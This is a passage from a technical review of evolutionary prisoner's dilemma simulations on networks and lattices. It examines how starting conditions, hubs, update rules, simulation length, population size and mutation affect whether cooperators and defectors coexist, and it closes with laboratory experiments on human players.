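Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues started every run with about 50% cooperators. Poncela and colleagues varied the starting share under the same rules, again with 4,000 players and an average degree of 4. They waited at least 10,000 generations, measured for another 10,000, and averaged over at least 1,000 networks and starting patterns. They found that a higher starting share had these effects:

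| | Erdős-Rényi | Barabási-Albert |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent cooperators | No effect | Moderate effect below b = 1.7, almost none above |
| Permanent defectors | Fewer | Fewer |
| Switching players | More | More at the expense of permanent defectors |
| Average share of cooperators | Higher, mainly at high b | Higher at every b |

Network structure largely determines which players can become permanent cooperators. On Barabási-Albert networks with b above 1.7, nearly all players above a certain degree cooperated permanently, and almost nobody below it did. The starting share of cooperators mostly affected whether the remaining players became permanent defectors or kept switching strategies.

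On Erdős-Rényi networks, cooperators needed a minimum starting share to survive at higher values of the temptation to defect, b. On Barabási-Albert networks, any starting share above zero gave an average final share above zero, at every b where both strategies can coexist. On both types of network, as on lattices, the final share levelled off once the starting share was high enough, although it kept rising slightly on Barabási-Albert networks.

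Poncela and colleagues called a player permanent if it never switched strategy during the measured generations. That doesn't prove it would never switch later. But the members of a core will never switch if their neighbours outside the core have too few links to ever earn more than them.

Two populations facing the same temptation b can also have different shares of cooperators because of how b changed in the past. Gracia-Lázaro, Floría and colleagues (2013), in *Cooperation in changing environments*, slowly raised and lowered b on both kinds of network. If b passed a tipping point, the level of cooperation did not return along the same path. If b stayed short of the tipping point, the changes were fully reversible.

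### Which strategy starts on the hubs

Where cooperators start can greatly affect their prospects, even when their number is the same. In *Influence of initial distributions on robust cooperation in evolutionary Prisoner's Dilemma*, Chen, Fu and Wang (2007) simulated 3,000 players on Barabási-Albert networks with an average degree of 4. They placed the initial defectors at random, on the players with the most links, or on those with the fewest. Players updated simultaneously under the Fermi rule with K = 0.125.

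When cooperators started on the hubs, even a small number of them led to a high level of cooperation at almost any temptation. Cooperation was fragile when defectors started there instead. If defectors initially filled more than half of all positions, starting with the best-connected, cooperators died out at every temptation.

Chen and colleagues point out that players with few links are rarely linked to one another. We can be more precise about why the threshold is one half in this kind of network. Each newcomer makes two links, and about half of all players never receive another. Two such players can't be neighbours, because the older one would have gained a third link when the newer one arrived. If defectors hold all the other positions, every cooperator has only defecting neighbours and earns nothing, so it almost always copies whichever neighbour it picks.

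### When hubs copy poorer neighbours

Hubs' strategies are much less secure if players consider how common a strategy is as well as how much it earns. In the model of Peña and colleagues, each player ignores payoffs with probability α and follows a conformist rule instead. The player picks a random neighbour and can copy it only if most of the player's neighbours use that neighbour's strategy. The larger the majority, the more likely the player is to copy. A hub can therefore copy a neighbour who earns far less than it does.

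In simulations of 10,000 players on Barabási-Albert networks, with an average degree of 8, b = 1.35 and no conformity, the share of cooperators slowly rose to about 90%, and both strategies remained. With conformity, runs quickly ended with all players cooperating or all defecting. In one such run, with α = 0.1, the largest hub started as a cooperator, but many of its neighbours defected in the first few generations. Around generation 100, the hub conformed to its neighbours and defected, and it soon had no cooperating neighbours.

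Cooperation usually drops at the start of a run, so conformist hubs may switch to defection before it can recover. A small change in the starting share of cooperators can therefore decide which strategy wins. Peña and colleagues found drastically different outcomes when they raised that share from 45% to 55%. Near 50%, either strategy could win in runs with the same starting share and payoffs. On rings, which have no hubs, the outcome depended much less on the starting share, and conformity helped cooperators even when they began as a minority.

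The Fermi rule can have a similar effect without any conformity. Pinheiro, Pacheco and Santos (2012), in *From Local to Global Dilemmas in Social Networks*, simulated 1,000 players with an average degree of 4. They measured whether the number of cooperators tended to rise or fall at each possible share of cooperators. On networks where everyone had the same degree, the population tended towards a mixture, as in a well-mixed snowdrift game. On Barabási-Albert networks, cooperators tended to increase when their share was above a certain level and decrease when it was below, as in a stag hunt.

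This threshold fell over time as cooperators formed clusters and occupied hubs. In one of two runs that started with 50% cooperators, cooperators stayed numerous long enough for the threshold to fall below their share, and they took over. In the other, their share remained below the threshold and they died out.

Pinheiro and Hartmann (2017) describe the same general contrast in *Intermediate Levels of Network Heterogeneity Provide the Best Evolutionary Outcomes*: very unequal degrees drive a population towards one strategy, while equal degrees tend to produce coexistence. But in *Temporal assortment of cooperators in the spatial prisoner's dilemma* (2020), only 17 of 6,300 runs on a scale-free network reached fixation. The median final share of cooperators on that network was 89%, compared with 100% on lattices and small-world networks.

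The noise level helps explain why the Fermi rule can produce either result. The two runs by Pinheiro and colleagues used K = 10. At that level, when a hub with a payoff of 30 picks a neighbour with a payoff of 4, it copies that neighbour about 7% of the time. At K = 0.1, the probability is about 10^−113. Fixation is still certain eventually, but at low noise a hub may keep its strategy for the whole of any simulation. Pinheiro and colleagues also note that rules under which players never copy a poorer neighbour can leave scale-free networks stuck in a mixture close to full cooperation.

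### How long a snowdrift mixture lasts

In a well-mixed snowdrift game, the time until one strategy takes over grows exponentially with the number of players. Assaf and Mobilia (2012), in *Metastability and anomalous fixation in evolutionary games on scale-free networks*, calculated how hubs affect this time under weak selection, using an update rule called link dynamics. The model picks a random link, and if its two players have different strategies, one reproduces at a rate proportional to its fitness and its offspring replaces the other.

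They concluded that the fixation time τ grows only as a stretched exponential of population size:

$$\ln \tau \propto w N^{\gamma}, \quad \gamma < 1.$$

The exponent γ depends on how quickly the share of players with degree k falls. If that share is proportional to k^−ν, with ν between 2 and 3, they obtained

$$\gamma = \frac{\nu-2}{\nu-1}.$$

At ν = 2.5, the exponent is 1/3, so the population would have to grow eightfold for ln τ to double. In a well-mixed population, doubling its size would be enough.

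This result was wrong for link dynamics. Sabsovich, Mobilia and Assaf (2017), in *Large Fluctuations in Anti-Coordination Games on Scale-Free Graphs*, revisited the calculation and found the same exponential growth as in a well-mixed population. The simulations that had seemed to confirm the earlier result used networks of 400 to 4,000 players. Sabsovich and colleagues did find a stretched exponential under another rule, a voter model in which fitness slightly changes the odds of copying.

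The difference comes from how much influence hubs have. Under the voter-model rule, a hub is as likely as anyone else to get a turn, but many more players can copy it. A few hubs therefore have a large effect on the outcome, as if the population were smaller. Its effective size is

$$N_{\text{eff}} = N\frac{\langle k\rangle^2}{\langle k^2\rangle},$$

where ⟨k⟩ is the average degree and ⟨k²⟩ is the average squared degree. Under link dynamics, a hub's many links let it spread its strategy more often, but they also expose it to replacement more often. These effects cancel out, so the effective size is simply N.

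The table shows how ln τ grows with N, leaving out constant factors:

| Degree exponent ν | 2012 result for link dynamics | Corrected result for link dynamics | Voter-model rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between 2 and 3 | N^((ν−2)/(ν−1)) | N | N^(2(ν−2)/(ν−1)) |
| 3 (Barabási-Albert) | √N ln N | N | N/ln N |
| Between 3 and 4 | N^((2ν−5)/(ν−1)) | N | N |
| 4 | N/ln N | N | N |
| Above 4 | N | N | N |

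At ν = 2.5, the exponent for the voter-model rule is 2/3, twice the value from 2012. On a Barabási-Albert network, hubs reduce the growth of ln τ only by a logarithmic factor.

These formulas don't carry over to the prisoner's dilemma. In both papers, fitness depends on the overall share of cooperators x. In Sabsovich and colleagues' version, it is

$$f_C = 1+w(S-P)(1-x), \qquad f_D = 1+w(T-R)x.$$

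In the snowdrift game, where S is greater than P, these fitnesses move the population towards a mixture of cooperators and defectors. In a strict prisoner's dilemma, S is less than P and defectors always have the higher fitness, so there is no such mixture. Hubs in this model also gain no fitness from playing more games, so the model lacks the mechanism that helps cooperators on scale-free networks.

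Effective population size may still matter, because if many players copy a few hubs, chance events at those hubs can end a mixture of cooperators and defectors sooner. But no single growth law could cover the prisoner's dilemma under every update rule, since under the rule used by Poncela and colleagues, a mixture can last forever with only five players.

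## How long and how large must a simulation be?

When a simulation ends with both strategies present, the mixture has lasted at least as long as the run. To find out whether it would last much longer, researchers need many runs at several population sizes, preferably including some in which one strategy takes over. In most published simulations, researchers instead run the model for a fixed time and report the average share of cooperators near the end.

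### What a typical run can detect

Following a common procedure, Peña and colleagues simulated 10,000 players for 10,000 generations, then averaged the share of cooperators over the next 1,000. They ran 50 simulations at each setting. Roca and colleagues also ran 10,000 generations before averaging over the next 1,000. *Offer of a reward does not always promote trust in spatial games* (2026) used a 300 by 300 lattice, ran simulations for 10,000 generations, and averaged over the last 5,000.

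In a metastable mixture, the chance of a takeover in the next generation stays constant. If the expected lifetime is τ generations, the chance that a run of t generations sees the mixture end is

$$1-e^{-t/\tau}.$$

If a mixture has a one-in-a-million chance of ending in each generation, it will end within 11,000 generations in about 1% of runs.

| Expected lifetime in generations | Chance that one run of 11,000 generations sees the end | Chance that at least one of 50 runs does |
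|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 67% | Nearly 100% |
| 100,000 | 10% | 99.6% |
| 1 million | 1.1% | 42% |
| 1 billion | 0.001% | 0.055% |

If neither strategy takes over in any run, we can still calculate a minimum for the mixture's mean lifetime, τ. The chance that n independent runs of t generations all stay mixed is $e^{-nt/\tau}$, which is below 5% if τ is less than about nt/3. Fifty such runs of 11,000 generations total 550,000 generations, so they rule out mean lifetimes below about 180,000 generations with 95% confidence. They can't distinguish a mean lifetime of a million generations from a permanent mixture.

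Researchers often accept this limit because they expect coexistence to last a very long time. *Evolution of social behaviors in noisy environments* (2025) notes that the expected fixation time in its model grows exponentially with population size, which is why studies of large populations tend to ignore fixation. Ignoring it is reasonable once someone has shown that fixation time grows exponentially for the game and update rule in question, but steady strategy frequencies in a single simulation do not show this.

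### Stopping while the share still drifts

The share of cooperators can look settled and then change again. *Evolutionary prisoner's dilemma game on hierarchical lattices* describes a simulation on a scale-free network made of tightly linked groups. Most small groups of cooperators died out in about the first 4,000 generations. The surviving groups held positions they could defend, but the share of cooperators kept falling in steps, so an average taken between two steps would look steady. Each step occurred when a single defector got into a group and its strategy spread to all the members.

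The drift can also favour cooperators. In *Temporal assortment of cooperators in the spatial prisoner's dilemma*, very few runs on scale-free networks reached fixation, and the share of cooperators in these runs generally increased over the generations. The median final share of 89% may therefore partly depend on when the runs stopped.

Some researchers stop a simulation only when its fluctuations are small enough. The simulations in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma game in Random Scale-Free Graphs* (2009) ran for 5,000 generations and then continued in blocks of 1,000 until the fluctuations within a block were no larger than 1/√N, where N is the number of players. For 10,000 players, that limit is one percentage point.

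Pereda and Muller (2026) used a looser stopping rule in *Long-range social pressure and the evolution of cooperation in multiplex networks*, where players face a lower temptation to defect against cooperators who have watchful contacts. Each run lasted at least 500 generations, then stopped as soon as the average shares of cooperators in two consecutive blocks of 100 generations differed by less than 0.01. Runs that never met this condition stopped after 500,000 generations.

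A steady decline in the cooperators' share of just under 0.0001 per generation would pass this test, yet cooperators would fall from 50% to extinction in little more than 5,000 generations. A random fluctuation could also hide a faster decline for long enough to stop the run. The test works well when populations settle quickly, but a slow decline can pass it as well as a stable mixture can.

### A decline with no natural stopping point

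Sometimes a strategy's share declines so slowly that the result keeps changing over a very wide range of run lengths. *Approximate master equations for the spatial public goods game* analyses an example without noise, on random networks where every player has four neighbours. Each player forms a group with its neighbours, and the group multiplies contributions by a factor r.

When r is above 5, defectors survive in clusters of one or two, which wander and merge as the gangs do in Szabó and Tőke's model. Without noise, the last cluster never disappears.

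Let n be the number of clusters. Each one meets others at a rate proportional to (n − 1)/N, which gives

$$\frac{dn}{dt}=-\frac{\alpha n(n-1)}{N}, \qquad n\approx\frac{N}{\alpha t} \text{ while } n \text{ is large},$$

where α is a constant and t is measured in generations. The share of defectors therefore falls as 1/t, whatever the population size. Simulations with 10,000, 50,000 and 100,000 players followed this law until only one cluster was left. The time needed to reach that point grows in proportion to N.

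In this range, there are about ten times as many defectors after 1,000 generations as after 10,000. The simulations in this range ran for 150,000 generations, compared with 5,000 for the other settings.

How the final outcome is classified depends on population size. In a finite population, one or two defectors survive forever, so both strategies technically coexist even though nearly everybody cooperates. On an infinite network without loops, two clusters may never meet, and the share of defectors stays above zero. *Approximate master equations for the spatial public goods game* notes that Szolnoki and colleagues earlier classified the same kind of slow decline, in a related game on a square lattice, as full cooperation.

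### Slow relaxation near a threshold

Populations also settle slowly when the payoffs are close to a threshold at which one strategy disappears. On the largest lattice that Villegas and Meloni simulated with payoffs exactly at such a threshold, the share of cooperators was still falling approximately as t^−0.45 after a million generations.

Under this law, a share of 10% at generation 10,000 would fall to 9.6% by generation 11,000, a difference that ordinary fluctuations could easily hide. The share would not reach 5% until about generation 47,000, or 2.5% until about generation 220,000.

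Cooperators can survive for 11,000 generations at temptations where they would eventually die out, so ending a run there can make the threshold appear higher than it is. Longer runs correct this error, but the required length increases without limit as the temptation approaches the threshold.

*Second-order freeriding on antisocial punishment restores the effectiveness of prosocial punishment* (2017) describes a more careful approach, used for a public goods game with four strategies. The simulations ran for 10,000 to 1 million generations before measurement, on lattices with 400 to 6,000 players on each side. The run length and lattice size depended on how close the settings were to a threshold and how large the patterns were. If a lattice is no larger than its typical patterns, the simulation can give the wrong outcome however long it runs.

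### Small populations that end by chance

Population size can affect the result. Pereda and Muller ran their model on the real social networks of physicians in four American towns, with 34 to 110 people in each network. Even when b = 1, which gives defectors no payoff advantage, average cooperation ended at 60% to 85% in three of the towns, compared with about 99% or more in artificial networks of 1,000 players.

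They attribute the lower averages to stronger random fluctuations in small populations. The averages are consistent with 15% to 40% of the runs ending in all D by chance and the rest in all C. In that case, no run would have ended with 60% cooperators, even where that was the average.

The same problem appeared in one of their larger networks, which had hubs. At one setting, 57.5% of 200 runs ended with more than 80% cooperators and 41.5% with fewer than 20%, so almost no run ended near the average of roughly 60%.

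Pereda and Muller also checked whether their main result depended on having 1,000 players. They had found more cooperation when watchfulness reached people up to four links away instead of only direct neighbours. They measured this gain again at eight settings with different population sizes. It differed from the original by an average of 0.16 with 250 players but only 0.02 with 2,000, and it never changed sign. This is good evidence that 1,000 players were enough to estimate the gain, but it doesn't show how long the mixtures would last, because they compared average shares and not fixation times.

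### A billion steps in an uneven environment

In *Predicting success of cooperators across arbitrary heterogeneous environmental landscapes*, Kargaran, Kaveh and Chatterjee (2026) compared the final outcomes for populations of different sizes. Players play the donation game on a ring or square lattice with death-birth updating. Half the sites are rich and half are poor, and cooperators give a larger benefit on rich sites. In the most uneven version, they give a benefit of 5 on rich sites and 0 on poor ones.

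They started with 10% cooperators and ran 100 simulations for up to a billion steps. The results on the ring depended on both population size and the arrangement of the sites:

| Players on the ring | Rich and poor sites alternate | Rich and poor sites are in separate blocks |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | All C | All C |
| 2,000 | Usually all C | Often still mixed |
| 5,000 or 10,000 | All C | Still mixed, with little further change |

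These results cover only runs in which cooperators survived. Kargaran and colleagues list 91 of 100 runs on the segregated ring of 1,000, and 55 of 100 on a segregated 20 by 20 lattice, as reaching full cooperation. But they also give a count of 100 for the largest populations, which they found stayed mixed, so the counts make more sense as the number of runs in which cooperators survived. If so, nearly half the runs on the smallest lattice ended with only defectors, and the averages exclude them.

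The payoffs explain why separate blocks preserve the mixture. Cooperators do well in the rich half of the ring, but in the poor half they pay the cost and provide no benefit. To take over, they have to spread through the poor half against a slight disadvantage. In the death-birth formulas for the ring, the chance that a border there moves in the cooperators' favour, divided by the chance that it moves against them, is

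$$\frac{1-w-2wc}{1-w}\approx 0.9975$$

if w = 0.01 and c = 0.125, the values used in the study's other simulations on the ring.

This disadvantage is tiny at each step, but it compounds. The ratios multiply to about 0.28 over the 500 poor sites on a ring of 1,000, and to about 0.000003 over the 5,000 poor sites on a ring of 10,000. Cooperators can easily cross the smaller region by chance, but almost never the larger one. The lifetime should therefore grow exponentially with the size of the ring.

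The simulations alone are weaker evidence for this growth than a billion steps might suggest, because a step appears to be a single update rather than a generation. Lattices of 22,500 players with alternating sites reached full cooperation within 40 million steps, and they would need far fewer than 40 million generations to do so even if payoffs had no effect. A billion updates amount to a million generations for 1,000 players but only 100,000 for 10,000 players.

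In 100,000 generations, a border that moved at random would typically travel about 300 sites. On the ring of 10,000 sites, two borders would each have to cross about 2,500 poor sites to meet, so the largest populations would have stayed mixed even if cooperators had no disadvantage on poor sites. In a fair comparison, every population would run for the same number of generations, long enough for a randomly moving border to cross the largest ring.

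*Statistical physics of human cooperation* (2017) warns that fixed differences between players or places can greatly complicate simulations of other models too, even those with only two strategies. The review suggests letting the differences change extremely slowly, which can speed up extinction without altering the final conclusion. This shortcut would not suit a study of lifetimes, because it changes the quantity being measured.

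### Can a lattice remove the all-defector state?

Chen, Zhang and Li (2026), in *Cooperation Dynamics with Environmental Feedback*, conclude that a lattice "eliminates the full-defection absorbing state". In their model, the payoffs depend on the share of cooperators, and those for cooperating and defecting gradually swap as cooperators become rare.

In their spatial simulations, Chen and colleagues placed 10,000 players on a square lattice and used the Fermi rule with a noise level of 0.01. They discarded the first 100,000 generations, averaged over the next 50,000, and repeated this 50 times at each setting. These runs are much longer than usual.

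The conclusion is still wrong if taken literally, because when players only copy one another, cooperation cannot return once everyone defects. *Protected domains and cooperative invasion on weighted networks* (2026) makes the same point about networks whose links differ in strength.

The simulations can support the more limited claim that the population rarely reaches all D within 150,000 generations. Fifty runs of this length total 7.5 million generations. If all fifty stayed mixed, the expected lifetime of the mixed population on this lattice would probably be above 2.5 million generations.

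A low average level of cooperation may combine runs in which cooperators survived with runs in which they died out. In simulations by Chen and colleagues with R = 3, S = 1, P = 0 and T = 3.5, populations that started with more than about 15% cooperators settled near 20%, while those that started with fewer averaged about 4%. Chen and colleagues interpret the 4% as a second stable level. But each average covers 20 runs, and four runs at 20% and sixteen at zero would also give 4%. At T = 4.5, the corresponding averages were 15% and 2%, which would fit cooperators surviving in about three of the 20 runs.

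The payoffs make this explanation plausible. When T = 3.5 and cooperators are rare, a lone cooperator earns 0 while each of its neighbours earns 6, so it disappears. In a two-by-two block, each cooperator earns 7 and the defectors next to the block earn 6, so the block can grow. A 100 by 100 lattice with 10% cooperators contains only about one such block on average, so only some runs would start with one. Plotting the 20 runs separately would show whether this explanation is correct.

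In another setting, with P = 2 and T = 4, all runs settled near 35% cooperators. But the well-mixed version also moves away from a population of all defectors and settles at 50% cooperators. The changing payoffs are enough to protect rare cooperators here, so their survival can't be attributed to the lattice.

Chen and colleagues found the same final patterns whether they started from a random arrangement or a central block of cooperators. They also report similar levels of cooperation on lattices of other sizes. These checks support the plateau they measured, but only fixation times, meaning how long it takes one strategy to take over, could show how long the plateau lasts.

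### A procedure for measuring how long a mixture lasts

A better approach treats the end of the mixture as something to measure:

1. **Vary the start.** Use high and low shares of cooperators, and both random and clustered arrangements. If the runs converge on the same share, the starting conditions probably don't matter.
2. **Vary the size.** Use at least four population sizes and give each the same number of generations. Include some populations small enough to reach fixation during the run.
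3. **Record every ending.** Note when each run becomes uniform and which strategy wins. Then plot the fraction of runs that are still mixed against time.
4. **Estimate the lifetime at each size.** Plot it against population size to see whether it grows logarithmically, as a power or exponentially.

A simulation that starts from a random arrangement of strategies can miss the most stable outcome, even on a large lattice. *Competition of individual and institutional punishments in spatial public goods games* (2011) reports that this sometimes happened in a game with four strategies on lattices with 7,200 players along each side. The population quickly moved into a less stable arrangement before the most stable one could form.

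A logarithmic vertical axis is useful for the plot in step 3 because a metastable mixture then gives a straight downward line once the initial changes are over. The lifetime is one divided by the steepness of that line (using natural logarithms). If some runs are unfinished, we can estimate the lifetime by dividing the total number of generations that all the runs spent mixed by the number of takeovers. For example, if 100 runs spend a total of 9.5 million generations mixed and ten of them end in takeover, the estimated lifetime is 950,000 generations.

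If the share of runs that still have both strategies drops early and then stays nearly flat, some runs lost one strategy before a stable mixture could form, while the others reached the mixture. Larger lattices should reduce this early drop if the cause is a shortage of clusters that can grow.

If a low and a high level of cooperation are both stable, the outcome depends on the starting share of cooperators even in a large population. Villegas and Meloni tested this with a mixture of two-player and three-player games on random networks of 500 to 50,000 players. The starting share needed for cooperators to succeed in half the runs barely changed with population size, but the range of starting shares with an uncertain outcome narrowed in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of players.

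### How lifetimes can mislead

Small populations can give a false impression of how the lifetime of coexistence grows with population size. Antal and Scheuring found that in small well-mixed snowdrift populations, this lifetime can be shorter than if payoffs had no effect. The weaker the advantage of being rare, the larger the population has to be before the lifetime starts to grow exponentially.

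The opposite mistake is also possible, because a lifetime can grow exponentially at small sizes and then stop doing so at larger ones. Ohtsuki and Kato (2014), in *Spatial effect on stochastic dynamics of bistable evolutionary games*, showed this for a game in which players do best by matching each other's strategy. The players live in groups arranged in a ring and occasionally change strategy at random. The population stays near one strategy for a long time, then switches to the other.

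On a short ring, nearly the whole population has to switch together, so the lifetimes of both states grow exponentially with the length of the ring. On a longer ring, a small region can switch first and then spread. For the less stable state, the exponent that determines its lifetime then stops increasing with the ring's length. A longer ring also has more places for such a region to form, so this state's lifetime should eventually fall.

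A mixture of cooperators and defectors could end in the same way if a large enough patch of defectors can spread through it. This is most likely near an abrupt transition, where the mixture and all D are both stable against small disturbances. The mixture's lifetime would then appear to grow exponentially with lattice size in tests on small lattices, but on a large lattice the mixture would end sooner than that trend predicts. The lattice sizes in step 2 should therefore extend well beyond the width of the smallest patch that can spread.

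Even a very large population can lose a strategy because it is still too small. *Phase diagrams for three-strategy evolutionary prisoner's dilemma games on regular graphs* (2009) reports such extinctions in a three-strategy game on networks of up to 25 million players. No fixed number of players is large enough for every model.

With these cautions, the patterns have the following meanings:

| Pattern | Most likely meaning |
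|---|---|
| Different starts converge, and the lifetime grows exponentially with N | A metastable mixture that could be permanent on an infinite lattice |
| The lifetime grows roughly as ln N | One strategy has a clear advantage, and the mixture is only a transition |
| The lifetime grows as a power of N | The game is near a threshold, or payoffs have little effect |
| The lifetime grows at first, then levels off or falls | A patch of one strategy can form by chance and take over |
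| Many runs end early on small lattices, but few do on large ones | Small lattices often lack a cluster that can grow |
| High and low starts stay apart at every size | There are two stable levels, or the patterns have frozen |
| No run ends at any size | The lifetime is probably more than a third of the total generations simulated at each size |

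## What if an extinct strategy can return, and what do people and bacteria do?

A takeover is permanent only if players change strategy solely by copying one another. If they sometimes switch for reasons unrelated to payoff, an extinct strategy can return, so neither cooperation nor defection takes over forever in any game. Games then differ in how much of the time both strategies are present. In some laboratory experiments, people switch often enough to keep both present regardless of the network.

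### A long-run distribution instead of an ending

Szabó and Fáth define mutation as a change of strategy whose probability does not depend on payoffs or on other players. Economists call it experimentation, and researchers studying human players often call it exploration. As long as every player has some chance of switching in either direction, any pattern of C and D can eventually turn into any other. Each mutation rate above zero then has a single long-run distribution over patterns (*Evolutionary dynamics on any population structure*, 2016).

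The distribution gives the fraction of time the population spends in each pattern and does not depend on the starting share. Mutations can also interrupt frozen mixtures and repeating cycles, so these are no longer permanent.

### Rare and frequent mutation

Suppose first that payoffs have no effect. *Coevolutionary dynamics in large, but finite populations* gives a critical mutation rate for this case,

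$$u_c = \frac{1}{N+2},$$

or about one mutation per generation in the whole population. Below this rate, the population spends most of its time near all C or all D. Above it, the population is usually close to half and half. For 100 players the critical rate is just under 1%.

When mutation is very rare, each mutant's strategy either disappears or takes over before the next mutant arrives. Let ρ_C and ρ_D be the fixation probabilities of a single cooperator and a single defector. If mutation is equally likely in both directions, the population jumps between the two uniform states and spends a fraction

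$$\frac{\rho_C}{\rho_C+\rho_D}$$

of its time at all C.

How rare mutation has to be for this depends on how long a mixture lasts. Suppose a mixture survives for τ generations on average, each player mutates with probability u per generation, and a mutant in a uniform population starts a new mixture with probability q. The population then waits about 1/(Nuq) generations between mixtures, so the fraction of time it spends mixed is

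$$\frac{\tau}{\tau + 1/(Nuq)}.$$

With 100 players, a lifetime of 20,000 generations and q = 1/4, the population is mixed 0.5% of the time at a mutation rate of one in 100 million, 33% at one in a million and 98% at one in 10,000. The last rate is still about a hundredth of the critical rate without payoffs. So a population with very little mutation can be mixed most of the time, even if imitation alone would eventually leave only one strategy.

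*The prisoners dilemma on a stochastic non-growth network evolution model* (2007) describes a similar effect on a changing network of 100 players. Chance fluctuations can destroy coexistence in small populations, but coexistence can persist indefinitely if 1% of offspring have the opposite strategy to their parent's.

Many papers summarise the long-run distribution by its average. In *Effects of Stochastic Games on Evolutionary Dynamics in Structured Populations* (2026), for example, selection favours cooperation if the average share of cooperators is above one half. Like an average over separate runs, this average cannot distinguish a steady mixture from a population that alternates between all cooperators and all defectors.

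### How soon does the population forget its start?

Black, Traulsen and Galla (2012), in *Mixing times in evolutionary game dynamics*, studied the mixing time of a population with mutation. This is the time until the probabilities of having 0, 1, 2 and so on players of one type are close to their long-run values.

They used a well-mixed population of 100 and two games. In the coexistence game, a player earns 2 against the other strategy and 1 against its own. In the coordination game, these payoffs are reversed. Stronger selection changed the two kinds of time in opposite directions:

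| Game | Fixation time without mutation | Mixing time with mutation |
|---|---|---|
| Coexistence | Rises | Falls |
| Coordination | Falls | Rises |

In the coexistence game, payoffs pull the population towards an even split. A stronger pull brings it there sooner and makes it harder for chance to eliminate a strategy. In the coordination game, payoffs push the population towards whichever strategy is already more common. Without mutation, a stronger push makes one strategy take over sooner. With mutation, nearly everyone soon uses the same strategy, but a switch to the other can take a time exponential in N.

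The payoffs that make a mixture last under pure imitation therefore also let a simulation with mutation reach its long-run average quickly, at least in a well-mixed coexistence game. A lattice may be different, because a mixture there can last once it exists but be hard to restart. Suppose cooperators can grow only from a 2 by 2 block, and mutation keeps a share u of an otherwise all-defector lattice cooperating. As with a random start, the expected number of such blocks among N players is roughly Nu⁴. With 10,000 players, a block appears about once in 10,000 generations when u is 1%, and about once in 100 million when u is 0.1%. The lattice could then stay for a long time in either of two states, nearly all defectors or a mixture, and its mixing time would be long, as in the coordination game.

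Mutation also damages existing clusters of cooperators. *How mutation alters fitness of cooperation in networked evolutionary games* (2017) simulated about 1,000 players with an average of four neighbours. On networks where everyone had the same number of neighbours, mutation always harmed cooperation, even though it favoured neither strategy directly. It did more harm when cooperators were common, because defectors appearing at random then broke up their clusters.

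*How mutation alters the evolutionary dynamics of cooperation on networks* (2017) found that mutation made populations on Barabási-Albert networks tend towards coexistence rather than towards one strategy or the other. Cooperation was more vulnerable on these networks than on lattices. Once a mutation had turned a cooperating hub into a defector, cooperation had almost no chance of recovering.

### Can more mutation produce a cooperative takeover?

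*A Mutation Threshold for Cooperative Takeover* (Champagne-Ruel and Charbonneau, 2022) seems to find the opposite, that enough mutation lets a cooperative strategy take over a lattice. But in its model, mutation changes players' error rates rather than their strategies.

Players occupy a 128 by 128 lattice and start with one of three strategies: always cooperate, always defect, or tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then repeats the opponent's previous move. Each player plays 2,000 rounds against each of its eight neighbours and then adopts the highest-scoring strategy nearby. Each player also makes mistakes at its own rate. A player that copies a neighbour's strategy also copies its error rate, which then changes at random with probability μ.

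Mistakes harm tit-for-tat because one accidental defection between two such players starts a long series of retaliations. Mutation creates differences in error rates, and imitation spreads the lower rates, which makes tit-for-tat more successful. When most players started with error rates around one in 10,000, tit-for-tat took over the lattice at values of μ from about 0.01 to 0.8. These results are averages over 20 runs of 500 iterations.

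A strategy that dies out in this model cannot return, because players never change strategy by mutation. The result is therefore compatible with the finding that random strategy changes break up clusters of cooperators. It also involves players who respond to one another's moves, unlike C and D. Without such a conditional strategy, lower error rates could not produce this takeover.

### People on lattices and networks

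Experiments can measure how often people switch strategies. *Human strategy updating in evolutionary games* (Traulsen, Semmann and colleagues, 2010) used many small lattices. *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale* (Grujić, Fosco and colleagues, 2010) used a single larger one. *Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner's Dilemma* (Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues, 2012) compared a lattice with a network that had hubs. *Static network structure can stabilize human cooperation* (Rand, Nowak and colleagues, 2014) arranged players on rings.

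The participants played for money, and everyone chose C or D at the same time in each round. All four teams also ran a control in which neighbours changed every round. The table shows the results with fixed neighbours:

| Experiment | Players | Rounds | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traulsen and colleagues | 15 groups of 16 on 4 × 4 lattices | 25 | Began at 70%, averaged 27% over the first 24 rounds |
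| Grujić and colleagues | 169 on a 13 × 13 lattice | 47, later 58 | Settled near 20% |
| Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues | 625 on a 25 × 25 lattice, 604 on a network with hubs | 51 | Fell from about 60% to about 30% on both |
| Rand and colleagues, laboratory | Groups of about 8 on rings | 50 | High, with no significant trend |
| Rand and colleagues, online | Groups of about 24 on rings | 15 | Stable or falling, depending on the benefit and the number of neighbours |

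In the first three experiments, cooperation was no higher in the long run on a fixed network than when neighbours changed. Hubs made no visible difference either, although they help cooperators in many simulations.

Traulsen and colleagues measured exploration by looking at players whose four neighbours had all made the same choice as they had, which left them no other strategy to copy. Cooperators in this position switched to D 28% of the time (in 45 cases), and defectors switched to C 25% of the time (in 1,400 cases). If all sixteen members of a group defected and each then switched with a probability of 25%, they would all defect again in the next round only 1% of the time, so all D is far from an absorbing state.

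Random switching alone would keep the share of cooperators at 25/(25 + 28), or 47%. The actual average was lower, which makes sense because players were more likely to switch to a strategy that earned more, usually defection.

Grujić, Röhl and colleagues (2012), in *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments*, used the same data to test whether exploration explains why the lattice made no difference. They simulated players who copied their best neighbour but also explored at the measured rate. Cooperation was equally low with fixed and changing neighbours, even on much larger lattices. Without exploration, clusters formed and grew on a large enough fixed lattice, while cooperation disappeared if neighbours kept changing. This is good evidence that exploration at the measured rate is enough to cancel the effect of a lattice.

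### Are the switches random?

Some of what looks like mutation is probably deliberate. In the 169-player experiment, Grujić and colleagues called a large group of players moody conditional cooperators. These players were more likely to cooperate twice in a row if many neighbours had cooperated, but were unlikely to cooperate after defecting, however many neighbours had cooperated. In the second run with fixed neighbours, 91 players fitted this description, 69 always or mostly defected, and only 9 always or mostly cooperated. Many participants said in questionnaires that they had tried to improve results for everyone.

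The steady 20% differs from the coexistence in the models because most players sometimes cooperated and sometimes defected, so the population was not divided into cooperators and defectors. Grujić and colleagues also simulated the "copy the best neighbour" rule on the same lattice with the same payoffs. Depending on how the simulation started, the share of cooperators ended at either zero or close to 100%.

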